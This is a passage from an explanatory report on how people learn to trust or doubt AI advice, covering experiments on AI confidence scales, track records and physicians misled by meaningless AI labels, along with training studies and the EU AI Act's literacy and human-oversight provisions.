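Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. The average participant started at about *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so they treated a stated 50% as 65% and a stated 90% as 89%. After each answer, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to the difference between *v* and the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). At the average learning rates in the overconfident group, one wrong answer at 90% confidence would lower *b* to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59. The person would then treat a stated 90% as 82% and a stated 50% as 55%. By the end, this group's baseline trust (*b*) had fallen to −1.9, so they treated a stated 50% as about 13%.

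A reversed scale is harder to learn because no change in baseline trust can correct it. People have to push their sensitivity to the AI's confidence, *w*, below zero, which means accepting that the AI is more likely to be wrong when it is confident. In the reversed group, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Their sensitivity had fallen to about zero, so they had stopped relying on the AI's confidence but had not learned to use it in reverse. According to the model, they adjusted their sensitivity much more slowly than the people who succeeded, but this mostly restates that they did not learn. Some may not have tried very hard, since they could earn at most 50 cents for correct judgements.

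Li and Steyvers' experiment made learning easier than it usually is. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that an ideal user would have judged 97% of them correctly, whereas the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested gave estimates that barely separated success from failure. The participants also saw 50 outcomes in about nine minutes. Li and Steyvers did not test whether people remembered the correction later or applied it to another AI.

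### What people infer from a short record

When an AI states no confidence, a user may have only its recent successes and failures to go on. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810, leaving out the fastest and slowest. Each person saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and said after each sequence whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. One group was told that the outcomes came from an AI's predictions of share prices, another that they came from a person's predictions, and a third that they came from dice rolls, which counted as successes above a fixed but unknown number. All three groups saw the same sequences.

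The estimated chance that a participant would count on the AI's next prediction was just over 20% when most of its earlier predictions had been wrong, and about 80% when most had been right. Participants responded similarly to human predictions. Their response to humans was slightly stronger in a regression, but there was no significant difference in a simpler test. For dice, the chance rose only from about 40% to about 65%. Participants were also less likely to expect another success from the dice when the sequence had ended with a run of successes, a mistake called the gambler's fallacy. The position of the run made little difference for the AI or for human forecasters.

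People therefore responded least to the most informative record. If the unknown number on the dice is equally likely to be anything from one to six, six successes in eight rolls imply about a 70% chance of another, and two successes imply about 30%, whatever their order. Daily share prices, by contrast, are close to unpredictable, and a forecaster who guesses will get at least six out of eight right about 14% of the time. But the results don't prove that people overreacted to the AI's record, because participants could answer only yes or no, and someone whose belief moved from 49% to 51% would have changed their answer.

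The researchers then told participants how many of their own judgements had been correct. They had arranged the outcomes so that typical answers were mostly right for half the participants and mostly wrong for the rest. Participants next chose whether to judge one more sequence from an AI or from a person. Among those who had been judging the AI, 65% chose it again when typical answers were mostly right and 47% when they were mostly wrong. Among those who had been judging people, 25% and 12% chose a person again. Poor results did not put participants off the AI significantly more than they put them off human forecasters. That may be because participants were reacting to their own scores, whereas the people in Dietvorst's experiments turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

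### When outcomes contradict the AI

Users may also fail to notice that outcomes contradict the AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 223 physicians to treat 60 fictional patients with a rare disease. The physicians read that an AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to an unproven treatment and half as less sensitive. They decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

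The AI's labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the treatment and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the treatment. Afterward, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment.

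| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

At the end of the first experiment, physicians also rated the reliability of the AI's classification. The average was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", although the outcomes had not supported the classification. Physicians who rated it higher did not favour the "highly sensitive" patients more when choosing whom to treat. The second experiment did not include this rating.

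The physicians' own choices helped make the labels look right. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, but only because more of them got the treatment. To find the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at the same rate of 70%.

In the second experiment, the overall recovery rates were also equal, but a typical physician would still have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after treatment and only about 8 of the others. Physicians may have made another mistake by reporting the share of treated patients who recovered without asking how many would have recovered anyway. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to that share (70%) in both experiments.

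The physicians had some reason to trust the labels. They had no experience of the disease and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it could have been sensible. Each physician also saw few patients, so in the first experiment a gap of about 14 percentage points between the recovery rates of the two treated groups would often have arisen by chance. But small samples do not justify the ratings in the second experiment, where a typical physician saw about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients, and the two groups recovered at roughly the same rate.

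It is also unclear how much the physicians' mistakes were due to AI. Members of the public made the same mistakes in a 2025 version of the experiments that did not attribute the classification to an AI. Neither version included a group that saw no labels.

### Why feedback at work is often weaker

The physicians in these experiments saw every outcome immediately, even for patients they did not treat. At work, outcomes can arrive too late to learn from. A radiologist may find out about a missed cancer years after she read the scan, when she no longer remembers the AI's assessment of it.

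When the events a system warns about are rare, users need a long time to learn how reliably it catches them. Suppose a nurse looks after 500 patients a year, ten of whom (2%) deteriorate, and her hospital's AI warning system catches 80% of deteriorations. It would catch eight of the ten on average, but a worse system that catches only 60% would still catch at least eight in about one year out of six. After a year, she often couldn't tell which kind of system she has.

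Acting on a correct warning can also make it look wrong. Suppose a system warns about 100 patients, 25 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and staff give all 100 a treatment that prevents 80% of deteriorations. Only five patients then deteriorate, so the warnings appear to be right 5% of the time instead of 25%. Staff who judge the system by these outcomes might start to ignore it, even though its warnings helped prevent 20 deteriorations. Bail judges have a similar problem, because they can't see whether the people they detain would have missed court or committed a crime if released.

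The outcomes users see also depend on whether they keep using the AI. If an AI succeeds at 80% of tasks, almost half of its users will see a failure within the first three. Those who give up at that point may never learn that it usually succeeds. Users who trust it too much keep using it, so they have more chances to learn that it is less reliable than they thought, but only if they check its work. Those who rarely check will see few failures and may conclude that checking is unnecessary.

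### Physicians trained to question AI

Training could teach people about an AI's weaknesses before they have to discover them from outcomes. General courses explain how AI works, where it tends to fail and why people tend to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence (automation bias).

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Between June and August 2025, the physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six ChatGPT diagnoses. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about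 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

| | No errors in the AI's advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points. Twenty hours of training did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. But the trial can't show how much the training helped, because every physician had received it. The training was valuable if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points overall, but gave no protection if they would have lost 14.

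The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so its result, like that of the mammography experiment, does not separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, tests the effect of access to a language model, but again everyone in it had received training.

To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to choose at random who takes it, then give both trained and untrained people a mix of right and wrong advice. The right advice is needed because a course might only make people more suspicious of everything the AI tells them, which can do harm when the AI is nearly always right. Researchers can't learn from a single 75-minute session whether the effect lasts or carries over to other kinds of cases, so they would also have to test people again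 months later and on different kinds of cases.

### Practising on the AI's mistakes

Trainees can also practise on cases where the AI is wrong. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of how physicians respond to advice, proposed showing doctors selected cases that would illustrate a system's strengths and weaknesses before they began using it. The study did not specify how this would be done in practice. A more recent pilot, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), gave second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then an exercise with a chatbot. If such a programme improves students' diagnoses, a trial would have to test the lecture and the exercise separately to show which one helped.

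Li and Steyvers' experiment is some evidence that practice helps, because people improved quickly when they saw both the AI's mistakes and its successes. However, seeing an AI's output is not always enough. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment studied 50 examples from the AI beforehand but still gave its probabilities the wrong weight.

If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a random set of 20 practice cases will contain no mistakes about 36% of the time. A trainer can instead choose a set with ten mistakes, but trainees may then think the AI is wrong half the time. They would need to learn how common the mistakes are as well as what they look like.

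Lessons about a particular system could be more useful than general warnings, because they tell users which answers to doubt. A radiologist who knows that an AI often mistakes a certain harmless blood vessel for an aneurysm can check for that vessel and accept the AI's other findings. But the lesson may be useless for another system, and it can become harmful after an update. If the new version no longer makes the mistake, the radiologist will reject correct findings.

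### Training in probability

Knowledge of probability should carry over better, since the same rules apply to every AI. A short lesson could explain that a 30% chance of rain doesn't mean rain for 30% of the day, or that a treatment's effect is the difference between recovery rates with and without it. A reminder of the second point might have helped the physicians who thought a useless treatment worked, although they had presumably learned it already.

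Herold and colleagues found a hint that such knowledge matters. They combined three measures into one score: participants' answers to statistical questions, their reflective thinking, and how prone they were to fallacies. Participants above the median responded to the dice's record about as strongly as to the AI's, while those below it responded much less to the dice. The researchers had not planned this analysis. People who reason well about dice may also differ from others in ways that a course cannot change. To show that training works, an experiment would have to teach some participants and not others.

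Even perfect knowledge of probability wouldn't tell a radiologist how much of her own evidence the AI has already used.

### What EU law expects of users

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on people learning to use AI critically. Article 4 deals with *AI literacy*, the knowledge people need to use AI competently and understand its risks. It has applied since 2 February 2025 to organisations that supply or use AI systems. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have human overseers who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it.

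*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended the AI Act. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others acting for them, but do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

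The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

Article 4 is based on the assumption that literacy measures make people better at using AI. This is plausible, but the trial in Pakistan can't confirm it. The physicians in the trial had completed a substantial course and still did much worse when the AI's advice contained errors. Employers therefore can't treat a certificate as evidence that someone will catch an AI's mistakes. The amended duty is more realistic because it doesn't require employers to guarantee each person's competence, but it also gives them less reason to test whether their training works.

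The assumption behind Article 14 is harder to defend as a general rule. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study could ignore the AI and had the data to show it was wrong, yet most treated patients according to its labels. The bail judges could also override their algorithm, and most did worse than it would have done alone. Oversight is more likely to work when people can check the AI's answer directly, as with the false alarms on brain scans.

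Article 14 covers how providers build their systems as well as training. A provider could test its design before the deadlines by planting errors in the AI's output and measuring how many of them overseers catch and how many correct answers they reject.
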